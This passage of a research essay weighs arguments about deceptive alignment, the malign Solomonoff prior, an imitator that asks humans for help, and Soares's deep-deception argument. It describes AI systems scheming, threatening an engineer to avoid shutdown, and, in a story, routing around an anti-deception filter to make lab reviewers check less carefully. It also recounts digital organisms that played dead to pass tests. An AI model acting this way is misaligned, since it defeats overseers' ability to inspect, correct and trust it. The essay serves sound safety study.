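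Carlsmith accepts that it doesn't, but he puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. If all we know is that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he recently chose golf over a much larger number of cinemas, we know that he doesn't always choose the most common option, but we still know little about his taste in food. Similarly, the success of neural networks shows that training is biased toward certain functions, but critics still have to explain why that bias would exclude schemers.

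This reply is stronger for predictors than the addition example might suggest. A network that has memorized its examples fails on new problems, so we can detect the fault from its held-out loss. But a deceptive predictor does as well on held-out text as an honest one, and it pursues the same goal before and after release, so we can't tell from good generalization which of the two training has produced. However, the counting argument still requires some reason to think that training selects among goals at all, and the number of conceivable goals isn't one.

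Belrose and Pope doubt that it does. They argue that a model learns many patterns of behaviour that depend on context, and that a "goal" is a summary people apply to those patterns afterwards. Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. In an example from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a hospital's software gets many possible plans for an operation from a language model, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. If the software searches through enough plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrators, because nothing in the scoring program favours such a plan.

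Carlsmith answers that people do sometimes act on goals they represent explicitly, as when someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to be in New York. The objection is much weaker if a model reasons about its goals as people do. If its goals are only loose summaries of behaviour, scheming becomes what he calls a much weirder hypothesis. Pure predictors look more like the second case, because nothing in their training requires them to act on a goal of their own.

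### Would the conditions develop together?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to the mechanism rather than the counting. It puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for powerful future systems that developers train first on text and then on human feedback. It argues that, in pretraining, a long-term goal and awareness of being in training each make a model more deceptive only if the model already has the other. Gradient descent works through small changes to the current model, so neither would provide a benefit by developing first.

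A slightly longer-term goal wouldn't be enough anyway. Pretraining covers so much text that a model partway through it would have a reason to wait only if it cared about events long after training ends. Caring about the near future would only distract it from predicting the next word. In later training on human feedback, according to the essay, the model will probably understand what its developers want before it acquires long-term goals, since pretraining has already taught it the relevant concepts. Gradient descent could then tie the model's goal directly to that understanding.

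The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks because, according to the 2023 paper, knowledge of its own situation can improve a model's predictions even if the model isn't deceptive. Training can therefore favor this step on its own. The step to a long-term goal is much harder to explain. Carlsmith considers the difficulty serious, but he isn't confident that gradient descent can't find a gradual path, and he compares the objection to the claim that eyes could never have evolved. He also suggests that goals may have no time limits unless training adds them. In that case, the model wouldn't need a separate step to make its goal long-term, although training would still penalize the goal whenever it made predictions worse.

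Carlsmith's own estimate for scheming, about 25%, assumes a model that already pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has had reinforcement learning on varied, long-running tasks. The essay's figure assumes less about the finished model, which explains part of the gap between 1% and 25%. Neither figure estimates the risk from a system that developers train only to predict, and the arguments on both sides suggest that this risk is lower. How rare deceptive models are among equally accurate predictors would still depend on the details of training.

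### What tests of deception can tell us

Whether any of this happens in practice is partly an empirical question, but deceptive behaviour alone doesn't answer it. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023, two researchers discuss what would count as evidence. Both accept that language models can deceive people under the right conditions, and one cites an experiment on insider trading by GPT-4. He points out that the same model would presumably just write a poem if someone asked for one. He doubts that a model has roughly the same hidden goal in every conversation, and deception in one scenario is about as likely whether or not it does.

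The other researcher thinks a model trained to predict many planners may use the same planning machinery for all of them, which would be weak evidence for something more persistent. People are another possible precedent, since they learn largely through prediction and reward and end up with some lasting goals. The sceptic accepts this as evidence but doesn't think it raises the probability of the hypothesis above a few percent.

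The Anthropic models in the more recent blackmail tests that Kutasov and colleagues describe had been through post-training as well as text prediction. Openly threatening an engineer to avoid a shutdown is strategic, but it isn't a clear sign of deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model would behave well whenever it thought that misbehaving could lead its developers to modify it. Anthropic's explanation, that the behaviour came from internet text, requires no hidden goal.

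The models that Tice and colleagues tested before post-training had learned only to predict text, and the one trained on ordinary text chose misaligned actions no more often than chance. A strong, consistent goal of avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources should have produced a clearer pattern in its choices, unless the model was hiding the goal, which seems far-fetched for such a small model. This is modest evidence against a persistent goal in small predictors, but we can infer little from it about much larger ones.

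The *Story Imprinting* experiment falls between these two cases, because its final stage of training rewarded only prediction but started from a finished commercial assistant. The resulting model hid its harmful intent from users, as a deceptively aligned model would, but an insult triggered this behavior. The result gives no evidence that the model had learned to predict the stories well in order to protect a goal from its trainers.

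## Hostile agents among the hypotheses of an ideal Bayesian predictor

The previous section was about what happens if gradient descent settles on a deceptive model. An ideal Bayesian predictor considers every hypothesis instead of settling on one. It gives each a starting probability, called its prior, and uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower that probability as data arrive. The result is the Bayesian posterior, which Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to learn. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that even this ideal predictor could give dangerous answers, because some hypotheses might contain intelligent beings with their own aims.

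### Programs as hypotheses

The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal for predicting a sequence of symbols. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print a sequence without receiving any input. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves its weight. The predictor drops the programs whose output contradicts the data so far. For each possible next symbol, it then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print that symbol next.

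Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints "01" four times and then endless 1s, and is 16 bits long. The shorter program has $2^6 = 64$ times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives the next symbol a 64 in 65 chance of being 0.

No real computer can carry this out, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general method can identify them. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program can be short in one language and long in another. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls both problems well known and notes that predictors based on different languages converge as data accumulate.

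The same calculation works for hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite symbols. If one of them has prior weight $w$ and gives the true probabilities, the predictor's total expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats, however long it runs. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, that is about 693 nats. The average excess per question therefore shrinks towards zero, but the bound does not restrict which questions the errors fall on.

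### Beings inside a program

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument with an example. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate her and the room she sits in, or the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then read off her typing. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Solomonoff induction favors shorter programs, regardless of how much computation they need. Simulating a universe takes far more computation than simulating a room, but the program might be shorter because the universe's starting conditions may be simpler.

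Xu compares the detour through another universe to an awkward programming language in which people have to type every letter ten times. In that language, the shortest way to write almost any long program is a brief command that runs ordinary Python code supplied as text. If the awkward language had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it.

The argument needs five premises.

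1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings realise that a predictor elsewhere may be running their universe as a hypothesis, and learn to control the part of it that the program prints.
3. Some of them care enough about other worlds to spend resources on influencing them.
4. They can make the program print our data correctly until a moment of their choosing, and then print whatever serves their aims.
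5. The program that contains them is short enough, compared with honest programs that fit the same data, to carry real weight.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program consists of the laws of a universe and a rule for reading off its output, and the universe's inhabitants think of the strategy themselves.

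### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is the easiest to support. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes and as many as 96, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at intervals, and guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would describe a universe with intelligent life. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Tiny patterns can grow forever, or copy themselves in a variant of the game, but both are much simpler than evolving intelligent life. Still, Xu thinks the data that identify an important decision in our world would take at least a million bytes, so even a much longer description of the universe would be a small part of the total.

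Premise 2 requires the beings to find the program's output without ever seeing it. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in a 2021 exchange with Christiano under the post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Suppose the beings know everything about their universe except 80 instructions that control printing, each with three equally likely settings. That leaves $3^{80}$ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and no amount of intelligence will help them guess the right one.

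Christiano answers that the agents don't have to pick a single combination. They can write the same message in many places at once, for example in unusually energetic particle collisions and in star-sized clumps of matter, and ignore any output they couldn't influence. He points out, correctly, that an honest program has to locate its data too. A hard disk on Earth is awkward to read from a simulation of physics, and he expects a rule for reading it to be much longer than a rule for reading a signal that an advanced civilisation built to be easy to find. But his confidence rests on intuition about programs that nobody has written.

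On premise 3, Christiano imagines a civilisation that uses a tiny fraction of its resources on the project and never learns whether it worked. It could even decide at random whether to take part, with a 1% chance of doing so, which would add only about 7 bits to the hypothesis. Cohen finds this behaviour odd for beings supposed to pursue their goals sensibly. Each departure from sensible behaviour adds only a few bits, but he thinks they add up until the beings' intelligence contributes little to the hypothesis.

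Civilisations with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could dominate any particular decision. Even if a hundred civilisations were equally influential, they could share that influence by each trying to sway a given decision with a probability of 1%.

Premise 4 is harder than it sounds because the beings can't observe our world. They would have to simulate many possible worlds, choose one, and print the data that a predictor there would be receiving. Their choice survives only if those data happen to match ours. They can improve their chances by ignoring most worlds, a step called the anthropic update. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose version of the prior favours them, and about only one decision in a thousand. Concentrating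 their guesses this way gives them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a hypothesis that spreads its guesses evenly.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) objects mainly to premise 5. Another program could draw directly from whatever distribution of important worlds the beings choose from. It would get the same 30 to 40 bits without having to describe a universe, its inhabitants and their interest in broadcasting to strangers. Both programs still have to specify which world the data came from and where in that world to look, so the beings have no advantage in locating the data.

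A defender of the argument can reply that "important decision" is hard to express in code, whereas a simple universe might produce beings who work out what the phrase means without making the program longer. The dispute is over which of two programs is shorter, and nobody has written either one. Abram Demski complained in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that most research on agents that arise inside trained systems had been informal or semi-formal. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe the same about our own lives and conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been supplying our experiences.

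Cole Wyeth at first found the argument hard to take seriously but came to respect it more. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he points out that Solomonoff induction doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. This looks like a mistake in the prior, because anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of that universe, and the mistake may leave the predictor open to attack. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the attack would work.

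### What twenty bits are worth

Suppose a hostile hypothesis turns out to be 20 bits longer than the honest one. It starts at odds of 1 to $2^{20}$, or about one to a million. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{honest})}.$$

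As long as both hypotheses make the same predictions, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so more data of this kind will never rule out the hostile hypothesis.

Suppose engineers ask whether starting a new machine will cause a disaster. The honest hypothesis puts the chance of disaster at 90%, and the hostile one puts it at one in a billion. The table also shows the opposite case, in which the hostile hypothesis is 20 bits shorter.

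| | Hostile hypothesis 20 bits longer | Hostile hypothesis 20 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of hostile to honest at the start | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| Odds after a billion identical predictions | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| Chance of disaster that the predictor reports | 90% | 0.00009% |
| Odds if the disaster happens | about 1 to $10^{15}$ | about 1 to 860 |

In the right-hand column, the engineers start the machine. The disaster destroys the hostile hypothesis's credibility, but only after it has happened.

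The permanent hostile hypothesis in the left-hand column has little influence. At odds of one to a million, it can shift the forecast by at most about one part in a million. It would take roughly a million hostile hypotheses of that length, all pushing the forecast the same way, to match the honest one. The danger therefore depends on whether hostile hypotheses are together about as likely as honest ones.

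The right-hand column is compatible with the guarantee for Bayesian predictors. With only these two hypotheses, the honest one has a weight of about one in a million, so the guarantee limits total excess loss to $\ln(2^{20})$, or 13.9 nats. The hostile hypothesis causes all of that loss on one question.

### Limits on computation

Solomonoff induction puts no limit on how long a program runs. A "speed prior" would also penalise the logarithm of the running time, so a universe that needs $10^{30}$ steps to produce a prediction would lose about 100 bits. This could heavily penalise hostile hypotheses, because their inhabitants have to evolve, discover physics and simulate other worlds before they can predict anything. Xu thinks it might help, but a universe in which intelligent life appears quickly could still do well.

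Another objection is that the beings live inside a program and so can't run Solomonoff induction themselves. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) doubts that they could control something they can't compute. For the attack to work, understanding the prior well enough to manipulate it would have to take much less computation than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, since different algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. People can also often prove something about a program without running it. It is unclear whether a similar shortcut exists for predicting what other civilisations will do with their predictors.

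Real neural networks can't run every program either, and none can simulate a universe for billions of years before answering. In a review published with Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy nevertheless argues that the problem isn't specific to Solomonoff induction. She thinks it threatens any system that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out what kinds of universe produce intelligent life. In her version, the predictor itself comes to believe that someone is simulating it, because this would explain why it is in such an influential position.

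There is no evidence that any existing network reasons about other universes in this way. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that anything people build would only approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument might not apply to the approximation. The literal story of distant civilisations is therefore a weak reason to worry about present systems. The posterior arithmetic carries over more easily because it applies to any hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the honest one until an important case arises, including a deceptively aligned network.

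### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

A predictor that could recognise hostile hypotheses could delete them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a safeguard that doesn't require recognising them. Their system imitates a human demonstrator by predicting what the person would do next and then doing it. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator.

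At each step, the imitator ranks these models by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator has the demonstrator choose the action.

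Suppose the actions are "approve" and "refuse". The true model gives them 30% and 70%, and a hostile model gives them 99% and 1%. The minimums are 30% and 1%, so the imitator approves 30% of the time, refuses 1%, and asks for help the other 69%.

The hostile model still has some influence. The demonstrator approves 30% of the requests that reach her, so the overall approval rate rises to about 51%. But if the imitator asks with probability $\theta$ and the true model is among those it kept, no action can become more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone. An action she would take once in a billion times therefore has a probability of at most two in a billion at that step. Small increases can still compound over many steps, so a long-run guarantee also requires the imitator to ask less and less often.

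Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the idea on an imaginary travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee it was replacing. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which involved a client request. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of client requests, and no client quit in any run.

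### The theorem and its price

The formal results assume that the true model of the demonstrator is one of the hypotheses and has some prior weight $w$. The probability that it always stays among the kept models is then at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right]\le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

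Because this sum is finite, requests for help must become rarer over time, although they may never stop. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also show that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model remains among those the imitator keeps. This result further assumes that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it.

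The constants are enormous. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and $\alpha$ is a hundredth of that, which gives a 99% chance of keeping the true model. With two possible actions, the bound on the sum is about $5\times10^{31}$, which allows more requests for help than anyone could answer. With the same numbers, the bound on unlikely events is uninformative even for a single step, unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about $10^{-1.6\times10^{10}}$. The travel agency did far better than its bound, which is around $10^{50}$ for equal prior weights. The theorem shows that the safeguard works in principle but gives little indication of how well it would work at any realistic scale.

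It also assumes that one of the hypotheses matches a real person exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that in many settings none will. Developers have to choose $\alpha$ by estimating the prior weight of a model they don't know, and the paper gives no general advice on how to do this.

Christiano responded under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper. He described $N$ equally likely models of a person, only one of them right, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action, and only the right model differs. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest, which output the correct action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to query the person every time. The number of queries grows in proportion to $1/w$, where $w$ is the right model's weight. If that weight is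 $2^{-100}$, the imitator needs about $10^{30}$ queries.

Cohen thought this situation was unrealistic because ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong models, which disagree with the right one all the time, and each request can remove a large share of them. The number of further requests would then depend on how much weight hostile models have compared with the right one. Kosoy sketched a simpler method that shows this dependence explicitly. Suppose a person always answers yes or no predictably, hostile models have at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the prior, and the right model has at least $\delta$. The predictor answers when the models predicting one answer outweigh those predicting the other by more than $\varepsilon$, or when all the surviving models agree, and otherwise asks the person. It then needs roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ requests. If the hostile models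 have an advantage of 20 bits, that is about a million requests, and an advantage of 100 bits gives the earlier figure of $10^{30}$.

Christiano accepted this analysis for predictable people but thought an advantage of 100 bits or more was quite possible. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, 100 bits is a very small difference. Cohen expected the right model to be shorter, because a hostile one has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, much as a compressed file unpacks into a larger one. He added that if Cohen were right, developers could just use the simplest model without a further safeguard.

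Christiano also worried about the compute needed to run many hypotheses at once. He compared training a neural network to finding the single most probable hypothesis, and efficient systems will probably run only one most of the time. Comparing a thousand models takes roughly a thousand times as much compute for each answer. Stopping to wait for a human whenever the models disagree may also be unsafe.

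### Later work on imitators

In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that an advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who had it would accept extinction, so an imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation. This is persuasive for a system that always imitates well, but Christiano's beings would do so only until the decisive moment. The broad argument therefore depends on the more specific objection that these beings are an unnecessarily complicated explanation of the data.

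Cohen and Hutter also answer an older argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a part of a predictor that decides what to think about next might try to take over the world to get more resources for prediction. They reply that such a part would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation it belongs to. A model of just this computation would explain everything the part had observed, and would be much simpler than one that connects its choices to events on Earth, so the part would have no reason to think that it could affect the outside world.

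Cohen and Hutter are less reassuring about agents built on top of predictors. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving too far from the original text predictor, an approach Hubinger and colleagues also suggested. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues find this penalty unreliable when the original model is a Bayesian predictor. Because such a predictor is uncertain about the trusted person, it assigns some probability to actions she would never take. If it gives a bad action a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of only about 14 nats, which a large enough reward would outweigh. The paper's alternative, which builds on the imitator that asks for help, would replace the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't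 do".

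## The deep-deception argument

The last two sections dealt with deception that has a definite source, such as a network with a hidden goal or a hypothesis with hostile beings inside it. Researchers who could read a network's reasoning well enough might catch it planning to mislead people and train that planning away. According to the deep-deception argument, they could succeed and still end up with a system that misleads people.

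Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made the argument in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He was answering researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that developers could simply train AI systems not to deceive. Two objections were already familiar: the tools for inspecting a network may be too crude to detect the beginnings of deception, and training against whatever the tools detect may teach the network to reason in ways that the tools can't detect. Soares thinks there is a deeper problem that better tools wouldn't remove.

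### Four premises

Soares argues mostly through a story, but his reasoning comes down to four premises.

1. Deceiving the operators would in fact help the system achieve its objective.
2. The system has general skills for finding useful facts and exploiting them, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in another form.
3. Training has taught the system to suppress thoughts that are recognisably deceptive.
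4. The general skills can combine into a plan that gains the benefits of deception but contains no thought that the suppression recognises.

If all four claims are true, a capable enough system is always at risk of misleading its operators, even though none of its skills is deceptive by itself.

Premise 1 is about the system's situation, not its thoughts. If the operators would stop a project if they understood it, a system trying to finish the project does better when they don't understand it. Training the system to avoid the subject doesn't change that. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* describes what tends to happen when designers forbid a behaviour but leave the objective unchanged. In its example, a system built to maximise happiness gives people heroin. If the designers forbid heroin, it switches to cocaine, and if they forbid a list of drugs, it starts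 researching new ones.

Developers can't solve the problem by also suppressing the general skills, because a system that can't combine useful skills in new ways is severely limited. Avoiding only openly deceptive thoughts leaves a system able to do nearly all of its work.

Soares argues that gradient descent may give no warning of deception, even though it changes a network in small steps, because a skill can develop gradually on thousands of honest problems and then produce deception the first time the network applies it to a problem where deception is useful. If so, success in making a weak system honest is little evidence that a stronger one will be honest.

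### The laboratory delay

In Soares's story, an AI system is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends batches of experiments to a laboratory run by people, who inspect unusually long batches and often reject them. Its developers trained it against deception, and it now has an internal filter that shuts down any reasoning that looks like the start of a deceptive plan, including thoughts about how to avoid an inspection.

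The system prepares its longest batch yet and runs a routine check for what could go wrong. It finds that record-length batches have led to disproportionately long delays. Following earlier work on making AI systems easy to interrupt, the developers kept rejected batches out of its memory, so it has no record that a rejection is harmless. It extrapolates from the delays it remembers and estimates a more than 1% chance that the new batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. Its training has made it very careful to avoid accidents of that size.

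It therefore studies the delays and finds that they depend on how novel the instructions are and what kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. The next step would be to think about the operators' inspections, but the filter blocks it. A separate monitoring process detects only that the work has stalled, and applies a remedy that has helped with many other problems, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. The laboratory becomes a graph in which some points represent operators and the weights on the links represent how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search then finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests before the long one.

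The filter doesn't react because it has never operated on graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic, since the system also solves those problems as graphs.

In the last step of the story, the monitoring process translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds that the system had all the knowledge it needed from the start. Something else must have blocked the original reasoning, so the system begins to investigate what is wrong with its thinking.

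Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, and expects real systems to reason in much stranger ways. He claims that any system able to solve hard problems must have reusable skills, and that these can always combine in ways its developers didn't foresee. In an extreme case, the system concludes that it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI system to do it, and leaving the filter out of the new system isn't a deceptive thought either.

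Mark Xu, who read a draft, wondered why the easiest way around the filter would be something as elaborate as a graph. Soares thought this was a fair question and didn't fully answer it. But a simpler workaround would make the problem more likely. For instance, the system could learn to send long batches on Fridays because batches sent then come back sooner, without having to know that the reviewers are tired by the end of the week.

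### When selection finds the deception

Arun Jose, another AI safety researcher, develops this simpler possibility in *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023). Misleading a person is a complex task, so something has to work out how to do it. Jose argues that this can happen outside the system's reasoning. If developers penalise deceptive thoughts but still reward results that are easier to get by deceiving people, trial and error can produce habits that mislead people without the system ever thinking about misleading them. This could happen during training, or after release if a system keeps trying different approaches until one succeeds.

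Suppose a company has 1,000 versions of an assistant that runs experiments. Of these, 990 are open with the reviewers and complete 70 out of 100 tasks. The other ten have some habit that discourages close inspection, and they complete 90. A detector of deceptive thoughts catches eight of the ten, because those eight reason explicitly about the reviewers. If the company discards those eight and keeps the version that completes the most tasks, it will choose one of the two that the detector missed. Without the detector, it would also have chosen a misleading version, but probably one that was easier to recognise.

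In this example, the company wants its reviewers to understand the experiments, but it penalises only reasoning about how to mislead them. Jose argues that selection will exploit any such gap. A reader of Soares's post suggested a human parallel from Robin Hanson's book *The Elephant in the Brain*. People are bad at lying, so someone who leaves a partner because of the partner's low status may sincerely believe that they just didn't get along. On this account, evolution produced the misleading explanation.

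*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further than either author, suggesting that a system with perfectly aligned goals could learn by trial and error that some forms of deception serve those goals better than honesty does. That is hard to accept as stated, because if people want to know the truth, a goal that is better served by deceiving them isn't perfectly aligned with what they want. It is much more plausible that a system trained to be helpful could learn to mislead people without any hostile motive.

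### Organisms that played dead

Jose's main example is a real case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, but improvements in replication speed interfered with the study.

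He tried to eliminate those improvements. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise again.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, in effect playing dead. The test deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that didn't replicate at all passed. Back in the normal environment, it replicated faster than its competitors.

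He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors replicated faster. If each survivor left 10% more descendants per generation than its competitors, its lineage would make up for losing half of the mutants within eight generations, since $1.1^8 \approx 2.1$.

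The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Jose describes this as noticing when something bad starts to happen and shutting it down. He doesn't find this strategy reassuring for AI, because developers might notice the danger too late.

A commenter replied that Jose had misread the fix. Ofria had changed the organisms' normal world so that it automatically killed the faster replicators, rather than watching the simulation and stepping in by hand. There was no longer a more permissive environment to return to after the test, so playing dead gained them nothing. The account by Lehman and colleagues is brief but fits this reading. Jose's one-sentence description of the fix is close to theirs, and his mistake was mostly in the lesson he drew. The fix removed the advantage of disguise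 rather than improving Ofria's ability to detect it, which in Soares's terms makes premise 1 false.

The case is good evidence that selection can produce concealment in things that can't think, but weaker evidence about AI. The collection contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how often such things happen. Digital organisms are also an especially favourable case, because faster replicators spread whether or not anyone rewards them. In a later discussion, Jose himself said that the case was not very strong evidence about realistic AI systems. He thought the general argument was clearly true in the limit, but that in practice much would depend on how capable the system is, how strongly its environment rewards deception, and how many ways it can affect that environment.

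### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models have found plenty of deception, but it is mostly explicit. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that compete by making bids and change their strategies over time. It inferred the intent behind each bid from the agents' own reflections, and concluded that the agents chose deceptive strategies explicitly rather than by mistake. When the process encouraged deception, agents went from choosing to lie to refining their lies. Encouraging honesty suppressed deceptive intent better in some models than in others. The experiment fits Jose's claim that competition can make deception advantageous. However, looking for intent in an agent's reflections isn't well suited to finding unintentional misleading habits.

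Training against deception seems to work on ordinary lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on a range of models that make statements they believe to be false. The best methods included prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples of honest behaviour. The system in Soares's story would pass such a test, because it never tells the laboratory anything false and only chooses when to send its requests.

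Detectors have a similar limitation. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a deception detector as a way to identify deceptive intent, which developers could use in safety evaluations, after release or during training. The Friday habit would pass because it involves no such intent. Training with a detector can also make a model more honest or better at evading the detector, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Detectors may still be worth having because they could catch a lot of ordinary deception.

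None of these experiments clearly shows deep deception in a language model. One way to look for it would be to measure what happens to the people involved instead of the model's reasoning. For example, researchers could check whether reviewers understand less about the experiments they approve as the system becomes more successful. A decline in their understanding would be a warning sign even if all the reasoning the researchers could read looked innocent.

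### Two ways out

Soares sees at least two ways to solve the problem. One is to make premise 1 false, so that deceiving the operators wouldn't help with any of the system's goals. Even if the system considered deception thoroughly, it would correctly conclude that there was no point. The other is to make premise 4 false by ensuring that the system never combines its skills to discover and exploit the advantages of deception.

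Soares thinks people who expect honesty training to be easy are assuming premise 4 is false. He doesn't claim this is impossible, but he thinks it would take a far deeper understanding of the system's reasoning than developers have. They might have to approve in advance the subjects it can reason about, have it raise an alarm whenever a new combination of skills sharply increases its expected success, and employ many experts to review the alarms.

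Several readers objected that the system in Soares's story was too one-sided. It wants to solve the engineering problem but has no comparable desire to be honest, only a filter that gets in its way. A system that also wanted to be honest would apply its intelligence to that too. It might look for ways its plans could mislead people and try to fix each one. One reader compared it to a business run by people with firm moral rules. If someone suggested turning a forbidden plan into an abstract search problem and hiring contractors to carry out the resulting steps, a colleague would point out that this was a way around the rules.

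In reply, another reader doubted that training would produce such a desire. "Design this bacterium" is a specific goal, whereas "don't deceive anyone" forbids a huge and poorly defined range of behaviour. Penalties for particular deceptive thoughts might produce only a collection of reflexes. As the system became more capable, it might treat those reflexes as obstacles, as the system in the story does. Developers can also only penalise the deception they notice, so it's hard to penalise deception without penalising getting caught.

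The reader who had first raised the objection accepted that this could happen but saw no reason why it had to. Nothing about engineering goals guarantees that they will win out over honesty. Suppose a system spends a share $x$ of its effort on honesty and the rest on engineering, and values the result at

$$\ln x + \ln(1-x).$$

This is largest when $x$ is one half, and it falls without limit as $x$ approaches 0 or 1. Such a system would never give up either aim completely, and it would have no reason to change itself so that it could. The formula shows that a stable balance is possible, but not that training would produce one. A system that spends half its effort on honesty could also still deceive people sometimes.

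Another proposal is to inspect the finished plan instead of the thoughts that led to it. Before sending the batch, developers could ask the system whether the chosen timing would make the operators check less carefully. This question is about the plan's effects on people, so it shouldn't matter that the plan came from a graph. The reader who suggested this recognised the main difficulty, which is that the system might learn to write plans that look innocent even when it examines them itself. In a related exchange, Xu told Soares that people working on honesty mostly want systems to report their own reasoning faithfully. Soares said he wasn't criticising that research, but he expected shallow training in faithful reporting to fail in a similar way as systems became more capable.

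### Reading objectives directly

Jose would rather make honesty part of the system's objective and verify that it is there. He points out that a system capable of deep deception could also work out that people are being misled, but it doesn't check whether they are. If its objective included not deceiving people, it would have a reason to check.

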